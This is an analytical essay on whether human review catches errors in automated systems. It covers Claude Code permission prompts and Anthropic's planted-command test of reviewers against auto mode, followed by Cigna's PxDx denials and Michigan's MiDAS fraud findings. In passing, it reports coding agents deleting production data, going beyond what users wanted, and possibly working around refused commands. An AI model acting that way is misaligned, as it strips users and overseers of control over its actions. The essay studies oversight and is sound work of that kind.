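Failing runs made up 71% of this test, far more than in most workplaces. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also interrupted 2 of the 25 runs that were going well. If those rates held in a company where 5% of 1,000 runs fail, it would interrupt about 48 failing runs and 76 sound ones. The interruptions did no measurable harm in the simulation, but if an employee had to decide each case, most of the cases would contain no error.

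## Approval prompts in Claude Code and whether human review works

Reviewers have little reason to read each case closely when almost every case is harmless. Developers who use coding agents face this problem. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user approves or rejects the action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often while thinking about something else. Anthropic has published figures on how users respond and a test of whether they notice a dangerous command.

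### What users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The group answering prompts may also have changed, because in March Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated check decides on actions instead of the user. The people still answering prompts in August were those who had not switched.

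These rates cover only the actions for which a prompt appeared, and many users had turned prompts off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users who tire of approving actions and turn the prompts off no longer count towards the approval rate, so 97% understates how much users let through.

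Users also give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how experienced users oversee Claude Code, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

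This is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the tool will have stopped earlier. Only some interruptions correct a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help.

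The two averages also don't show that automatic approval and interruptions occurred in the same sessions. A developer might automatically approve everything in one session without watching, then interrupt often in another session with manual prompts. Anthropic could check this by calculating the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone. If experienced users interrupt those sessions more than newcomers do, on tasks of similar difficulty, the experienced users are probably monitoring Claude's work.

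### Two companies with the same log

Anthropic calls the loss of attention from constant clicking "approval fatigue", and it considers a 97% approval rate a sign that many users approve by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving instead of growing trust. But the same rate would also result from perfect review of an agent that rarely does anything dangerous. Suppose two companies each log 1,000 permission prompts in a month, with these invented results:

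| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected because the command was dangerous | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected because the user wanted something else | 28 | 28 |
| Approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous commands among those approved | 0 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of dangerous commands caught | 100% | 10% |

Suppose two companies' logs each show 998 approved commands and two rejected ones, with the same reasons for rejection. At Company A, only the two rejected commands were dangerous, so its approval rate is right. At Company B, developers also approved 18 dangerous commands. The logs don't show this difference because neither company recorded how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Company B would learn about its 18 misses only after they caused damage, and only if someone traced that damage back to an approval.

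Even a small test with planted errors would distinguish the companies. Suppose each company replaces the text of 40 prompts, spread across its developers, with dangerous commands that will not run. If Company A's developers reject 38 and Company B's reject 4, the 95% intervals for the catch rate are 83% to 99% and 3% to 24%, which do not overlap.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many dangerous commands reviewers missed. If they catch a share *d* of dangerous commands and have rejected *k* real ones, the total was probably about *k*/*d*. For Company B, that is 2/0.1 = 20, of which 18 went unnoticed. For Company A, it is 2/0.95, or about 2.1. These estimates are rough because each is based on only two real catches. They also assume that the planted commands are about as hard to recognise as the real ones, which the test's designers have to ensure.

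Careful reviewers can still have a poor catch rate if the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let all actions run without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still approve a deletion.

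Rejections can also be misleading, because the agent may achieve the same effect with a different command. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. A log that counts a rejection as a successful intervention would be wrong if the agent worked around it, so the trace has to connect the refused action with what the agent did next.

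### Planted commands and 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm.

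The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%). They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By the formula for worthwhile reviews, each prompt would then prevent about 70% less loss.

Even these low figures may overstate how carefully the testers reviewed prompts. Claude Code's users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, presumably often for reasons unrelated to danger. If the testers also rejected 3% of prompts regardless of content, that would account for about 32 of their 143 rejections. The 5% rejection rate late in the session would then be barely above that baseline, which would mean that hardly anyone was still reading. The testers' rejection rate for safe commands would have settled the question, but Anthropic did not report it.

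The test does not show that approval fatigue caused the decline, although that is the obvious explanation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test compares different people rather than the same person when fresh and when tired. Testers who click quickly from the start may get through more prompts, which would make them overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random, or how many testers were in the late group. A better test would use only sessions with well over 50 prompts, place the command at a random position, and compare testers who saw it early with those who saw it late.

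The results may also not carry over to developers at work, who might catch more or fewer dangerous commands than the testers did. Testers have no code of their own to lose, so they may be less careful than a developer with a live database. But testers who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and a "clearly dangerous" command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. The catch rate is so low that developers could catch three times as many of these commands as the testers did and still miss more than half.

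Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed, which leaves 110 that got past both. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the software may also have been hard for people. A company that combines two checks shouldn't multiply their miss rates, because the checks may not fail independently.

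Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced that new sessions on most of its plans would use auto mode from 14 August. In the same announcement, it told customers that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the comparison, though it doesn't make the count of 143 wrong. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a low standard. It did not test a form of human review designed to work well.

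The announcement also compares real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

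This is weaker evidence than the planted test. Users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because their work is riskier. The rates also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures, since Anthropic gives none), the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval would look slightly safer. To rule out an effect from different flagging rates, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

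### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Few companies can recruit a thousand testers, but most could look for signs of weak review in records they already have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose that organisations watch for several patterns:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays constant.
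- Review time does not increase when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- Reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, or as the work becomes more complex.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

The paper is a position paper and doesn't test any of the signs on agents. The signs about review time and disagreement come from earlier research, and the paper adds the one about requests for information. Each sign can have a harmless cause. Reviewers get faster as they learn the work, and they disagree less if the agent improves. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% in Claude Code fits the sign about disagreement, but a better model could also explain it.

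*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) partly tests whether human review works. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a planted defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a planted silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it in.

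They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, but inactivity was rarely the reason. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached on the silent-defect tasks | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
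| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced this kind of evidence but did not realise what it meant.

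An organisation that looked for the fourth sign, a reviewer who stops seeking information, would have seen no cause for concern in 65 of these 71 tasks, although the defect survived in most of them. To be useful, the log would have to record what each check covered, because an entry such as "ran three tests" doesn't show that none of the tests included a refund.

Review time was a better indicator of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of that gap exists because repairing a defect takes time, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes would probably not produce the same catch rate. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rate and cursor distance did not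 distinguish success from failure, so software that measures engagement by activity would be of little use here.

The experiment is less informative about the other signs. Review time that doesn't vary with complexity is a warning only if the organisation can measure complexity, and the size of a task may be a poor guide to how hard its errors are to find. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task of the same general kind. Six tasks are also too few to reveal a slow decline in disagreement, though there was a hint of a fast one. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the effect may not replicate, but if it does, a manager could infer little about the following week from a burst of careful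 review after an incident.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether the code is correct. In 34 of 43 failed tasks, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects participants fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Anthropic's experienced users may therefore be no better at catching an agent's errors because of their familiarity with it.

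Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals trigger a warning can wait before approving without reviewing the request.

Planted errors, which the paper calls canaries, are a harder test to pass without reading, provided reviewers cannot recognise them. But they are a poor way to rank employees. If one reviewer catches 1 of 10 planted errors, the 95% interval for that person's catch rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Pooled results for a team are far more reliable. The paper suggests using missed canaries to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. It would make sense to treat the warning signs as a reason to plant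 errors in a particular queue, since none of them is enough to show that review there has failed.

### Automating the check or redesigning the decision

This evidence could support having software take over most of the checking. An automated check does not tire, and in Anthropic's test it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. People also have too little time to review everything agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did in August. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic had already argued in February that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

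The automated check also makes mistakes. In its March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its developers have since strengthened it, but its misses have wider consequences than those of one tired person, because the same kind of command may get through for every customer. The check therefore needs to be tested with planted errors as much as human reviewers do, with new ones after each update.

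The other reading is that people review badly because they face too many decisions with too little information, and would do better with fewer, clearer ones. Anthropic's data offer some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the most common type of prompt in commercial tools, a single line with the raw command, is also among the least informative. Approving a plan replaces many such prompts with one decision that a person can think about.

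The 39% does not show that users catch more errors in plans. A user may reject a plan because reading it gave them a better idea, and nobody has reported planting errors in these plans to see how many users find. Agents may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do.

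Human review can also be a formality for larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four analytical decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

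Both options were defensible, so the analysts made no error by agreeing. But an audit trail would have attributed these choices to them, even though a coin flip had largely determined the outcome. Organisations can use the same method to test the review of judgement calls, where planted errors don't work because there is no single right answer. They can randomly vary which reasonable option the agent recommends and measure how closely people's choices follow. As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. An auditor can then see from the log how often reviewers changed their view.

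Anthropic's test cannot show which of the two readings is correct, because it compared an automated check with approval of individual commands, which should not be the main safeguard under either reading. A more informative trial would add a third group in which software handles routine commands and a person sees only the rare actions that nobody could undo, with the effect spelled out. For the PocketOS deletion, that person would have seen a warning that the volume held live customer data and that the deletion was permanent. Researchers could then plant the same dangerous actions in all three groups and count how many took effect.

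The case for a combination is strong, but it will rest more on reasoning than measurement until someone runs that trial. The evidence against per-command prompts is good, and a few well-informed confirmations take little effort. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in recent versions of Claude Code, though manual mode is still available, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can follow that advice only if they notice that such a change is coming, which is difficult once the prompts have stopped. A tool that can recognise an irreversible action could prompt the user for a decision at that point instead of relying on them to notice it.

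## Cigna's medical reviews of 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These records of review time were enough to raise doubts about whether the doctors were reviewing claims at all, whereas Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how few of them its testers caught.

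### Matching codes and signing in batches

The denials came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. When a doctor bills Cigna for a test, the claim includes codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. The PxDx software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

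Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

A diagnosis code can leave out the reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of a deficiency, although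 he could hardly have been diagnosed without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid for many cheap tests without review, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, roughly the price of the test. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than a full review would have cost, so the saving depended on signing denials quickly.

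The formula for worthwhile reviews partly supports Cigna. Suppose a full review costs $200 and a wrong denial costs the patient $350. The review pays for itself only if it would correct more than 57% of denials. But Cigna could have chosen something between a full review and almost none. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour (also an invented figure), a two-minute review costs $5 and is worthwhile if it corrects about 1.4% of denials. Cigna would have needed roughly 30 full-time doctors to give every denial two minutes.

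### What an average of 1.2 seconds can establish

At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials that Cigna's doctors signed over two months amount to 100 hours of review in total. The 60,000 that one doctor signed in a month amount to 20 hours. ProPublica's figures for three doctors add up to about 264,000 denials in the first two months of 2022, so those three apparently signed most of the 300,000.

The average can't show how long anyone spent on van Terheyden's claim. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. The doctor might have looked at every claim for about a second, or signed 49 without reading them and spent nearly the whole minute on the other one.

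However, the average limits how many claims could have had a longer review. If a share *f* of the claims took at least *t* seconds each, those claims alone add at least *f* × *t* seconds to the average, so *f* cannot exceed 1.2/*t*. At most 2% of the claims could have had a minute or more, and at most 0.5% four minutes or more. Even if the true average was ten times as high, at most 20% could have had a minute or more.

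A short average review time can look worse than it is when doctors review claims in batches. If all 50 claims are for vitamin D tests with the same unaccepted diagnosis, a doctor can read the coverage policy once and confirm the mismatch for all of them. That would check the software's matching, but not whether a particular patient needed the test.

Cigna could also log whether the doctor opened the patient's file before signing, which would show whether the doctor considered the patient. The log would need to distinguish a file that the doctor ignored from one that Cigna never had, since an insurer may receive little more than codes with a routine bill. If Cigna never had the file, it would have to request the records before anyone could review them. A doctor can also open the file and still make a bad decision, as van Terheyden's first appeal illustrates.

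It would also help to count the claims that doctors removed from a batch and paid. As with any approval rate, a count of zero could mean either that the denials were correct or that doctors missed the errors. To find out which, skilled staff would have to re-check a random sample of the denials against the full records.

### Cigna's reply

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna answered the reporting with eight points.

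| Cigna's point | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| PxDx speeds up payment, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code or appeal | Remedies after a denial |
| The check happens after treatment, so no patient loses care | The kind of harm |
| It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures | The size of the harm |
| Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and the denials are under 1% of all its claims | How common denials are |
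| Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them | Who bears the cost |
| The software sorts codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning | The type of software |
| Medicare uses a similar process, and Cigna's medical directors review claims whose codes don't match | The review itself |
| Savings go to Cigna's clients, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims | Motive |

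Only the seventh point addresses the charge that doctors did not review the denials, and it includes no description of what the review involved. The 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see, but the charge is about the other 6%.

Several of the other points matter for judging the harm. A wrong denial of a $350 test after treatment is less serious than a refusal to pay for surgery that the patient then can't have. The point about bills is weaker because it doesn't cover patients who saw an out-of-network doctor, and an in-network doctor who can't bill the patient loses the money instead.

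Cigna (2023) repeated in a July press release that the PxDx software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". PxDx appears to be a fixed list with no machine learning, but most programmers would call a procedure for matching codes an algorithm. The label matters little in judging whether Cigna automated too much, because a simple list can also replace a doctor's judgement.

The comparison with Medicare has a similar weakness. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for coding errors but not on medical grounds. Cigna's letters gave a medical reason and carried a doctor's signature. Anyone who later used such a letter as an audit trail would conclude that a doctor had made a medical judgement, whether or not one had.

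Cigna gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing it wrote with patients who were suing it. The company called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but offered no other. It said medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information that came with the claim, but it did not list the patient's file. If the description is right, the two sides disagree less about what the doctors did than about whether it counts as a medical review.

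### When review time becomes a target

Goodhart's law may also apply to Cigna's review times, because the company tracked its doctors' output on a monthly dashboard, a spreadsheet that let more than 70 of them compare their results. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined the dashboards for January and February 2022, the same two months as the three doctors' PxDx totals.

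The dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time". For a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance, it was four minutes. Cigna described handle times as the average its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former medical director, said they were maximums. Each doctor also had a score, which Cigna declined to explain. For each doctor, Rucker and Armstrong multiplied the number of cases by their handle times and divided by the hours worked. This formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, and for all but one of the rest it came within one or two percentage points.

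In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. Under Rucker and Armstrong's formula, a doctor who handles only four-minute cases must average no more than 5.7 minutes on each to reach 70%. A doctor who takes eight minutes scores 50%, even if the extra time prevents a wrong denial. Day caught several errors by nurses who prepared the files, including a neck scan that should have been a hip scan, but this didn't raise her score. She said that when doctors asked how often appeals overturned their decisions, nobody would tell them.

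The dashboard now gave doctors a reason to keep to the handle time, however hard the case was. If Cigna recalculated its averages as they sped up, the time allowed would have shrunk further. Cigna could instead have used the same data to look for careless reviews. Some doctors scored above 100%, which means they cleared cases faster than average, and a manager could have checked their decisions first.

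Cigna disputes much of this. It told Rucker and Armstrong that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, that the dashboard was mainly used to plan staffing, and that doctors' pay did not depend on denials or handle times. But it said managers might use the score to discuss an unusually slow doctor's work. In a 2019 email, Day's manager had named case volume as one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna said in 2024 that it was reassessing the dashboard. Day's account concerns individual cases, so it doesn't explain the pace of PxDx, where the batches alone made fast signing possible.

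### The congressional inquiry and the lawsuit

After the first article, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, asked Cigna for its records on PxDx. ProPublica reported that her letter cited an 80% reversal rate. That figure came from appeals of prior authorisation denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for people on Medicare, so it is not the error rate of PxDx. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials and won about 80% of the appeals, so the known reversals were about 16% of denials.

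PxDx checks different claims, and it does so after treatment. Rodgers herself wrote only that the figures might be illustrative. Her committee asked separately how often patients appealed PxDx denials and won. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that 5% would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the tests. It allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. The patients said that, under their plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used the system. The judge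 rejected a reading of the plans under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to accept the patients' allegations as true at this stage, so he made no finding that the doctors had failed to review claims.

Three of the six patients could not pursue the legal claims about PxDx because Cigna's evidence indicated that PxDx had never handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' insurance claims had none. According to two patients' benefit forms, which Cigna (2024) had cited earlier, one patient's plan did not cover the service, and Cigna had closed the other's insurance claim because it never received medical records. The patients had no evidence to the contrary.

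Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several cases have denied that an algorithm handled the claims, and that patients struggle to prove otherwise. Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining patients, relies partly on indirect evidence, a 2016 letter that mentions PxDx, but Cigna (2025) denied sending it. A log entry naming the process behind each decision would be better evidence, but the insurer holds that log.

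The case has since narrowed and slowed. One of the three remaining patients left the suit in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by later that month, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit against UnitedHealth, over an algorithm called nH Predict, has also survived a major challenge, and the company has had to turn over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

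Lawmakers have begun to address automated denials. The benefits consultancy NFP describes bills in several states and a US Senate committee's finding that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. California already required a qualified physician to make denials on medical grounds, and the patients rely on that rule in their lawsuit. The state's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, extends the principle to AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software is not an algorithm. However, Cigna has argued in the California case that federal law on employee benefits overrides such state claims.

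Cigna plans to automate more. In September 2026 it announced a $3 billion productivity programme that includes AI, according to *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

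## Michigan's automated fraud findings and their re-examination

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings and reversed about 70% of them. Nobody has published a similar review of the denials that Cigna's doctors signed, so their error rate is unknown.

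The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. It cost about $44 million, and one aim was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the state unemployment agency's staff (Charette, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). The state also had reason to look harder for fraud, because its Auditor General had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

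### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

People who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan report their earnings weekly. Employers report wages quarterly and can dispute a former employee's claim. MiDAS compared these records for mismatches.

Many mismatches had innocent explanations. Northern Express describes a part-time worker named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, but the employer had given the agency her actual pay for each week. The figures differed, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding that took her a year and a half to overturn.

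After a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire with two questions. The Auditor General's April 2016 audit, which Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes at length, describes how the answers led to a finding:

- The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. "Yes" meant fraud.
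- It also asked why the claimant had felt entitled to the benefits and offered a list of reasons. "No" to the first question still meant fraud if the claimant ticked any of three of them. The audit gives needing the money as an example of an answer that may not prove intent.
- No answer also meant fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, told Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that people had 10 days to reply.

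Fraud requires intent, and a wage mismatch can show at most that a claimant was overpaid. The evidence of intent therefore had to come from the questionnaire, which did not explain the mismatch to the claimant. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone overpaid $6,000 could owe $30,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

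### Notices that did not arrive

Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that some findings concerned benefits from as far back as 2007. The agency mailed notices to addresses that people had left years earlier. It also put notices in online accounts that claimants had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when their tax refund disappeared.

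The Auditor General examined 60 fraud findings, 46 of which concerned 22 people who had not answered the agency's request for information. Penalties for those 46 findings totaled $184,795. If the sample is typical, about three quarters of all the findings involved someone who had not responded. The agency had not warned people that failing to respond would count as fraud, but the auditor still concluded that the agency's attempts to obtain information had met state and federal requirements.

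A record that a questionnaire was sent doesn't show whether the recipient ignored it or never saw it. The agency could have logged returned letters and unopened online messages separately, and used those entries to stop a case before MiDAS treated the lack of a reply as an admission.

### Re-examining the findings

The agency turned off fully automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, then began re-examining the old ones at the request of Sander Levin, a member of Congress. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462 in the first batch. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers an interim batch with some staff involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency,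 2017) gives the final totals, and *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) gives the exact number of reversals.

| Findings | Re-examined | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
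| Referred to an investigator, final | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All, final | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The 93% figure is the best known, and Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the final rate was much lower. If all 22,427 cases in the first batch remained in the "computer alone" group, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other 17,768 in that group. The early cases were evidently not representative of the rest, and a random sample would have given a better estimate much sooner.

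A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency wrote that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, and they were the basis for the fourfold penalty.

### Comparing automatic and staff-assisted findings

Findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often as automated ones (final rates of 44% and 85%), but the employees may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random. MiDAS issued a finding automatically when a claimant gave no answer or ticked certain boxes, so the cases that reached an investigator may have come with fuller answers or stronger evidence, which would by itself have lowered their error rate.

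The review has another selection problem, because it covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator looked at a suspicion and dropped it, the case never entered the count. Two imaginary offices illustrate how much this could matter:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicions sent to investigators | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real fraud among them | 150 | 560 |
| Innocent people the investigators cleared | 732 | 0 |
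| Fraud findings issued | 268 | 1,000 |
| Wrong findings | 118 | 440 |
| Share of findings that were wrong | 44% | 44% |

Office A's investigators clear 86% of the innocent people, while Office B's clear nobody but receive better cases. Michigan's 44% could have come from either kind of office, and the agency's announcements don't include the number of suspicions that investigators dropped. To measure the effect of staff, the agency would have needed to send a random share of suspicions to investigators, hold back penalties in both groups, and have people who didn't know which group each case was in re-check all the decisions.

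The division of cases between the two groups is also uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. In August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, although the overall review had grown. The agency did not explain the change. Some cases may have moved to the other group because an employee's involvement had been too slight to count as an investigation.

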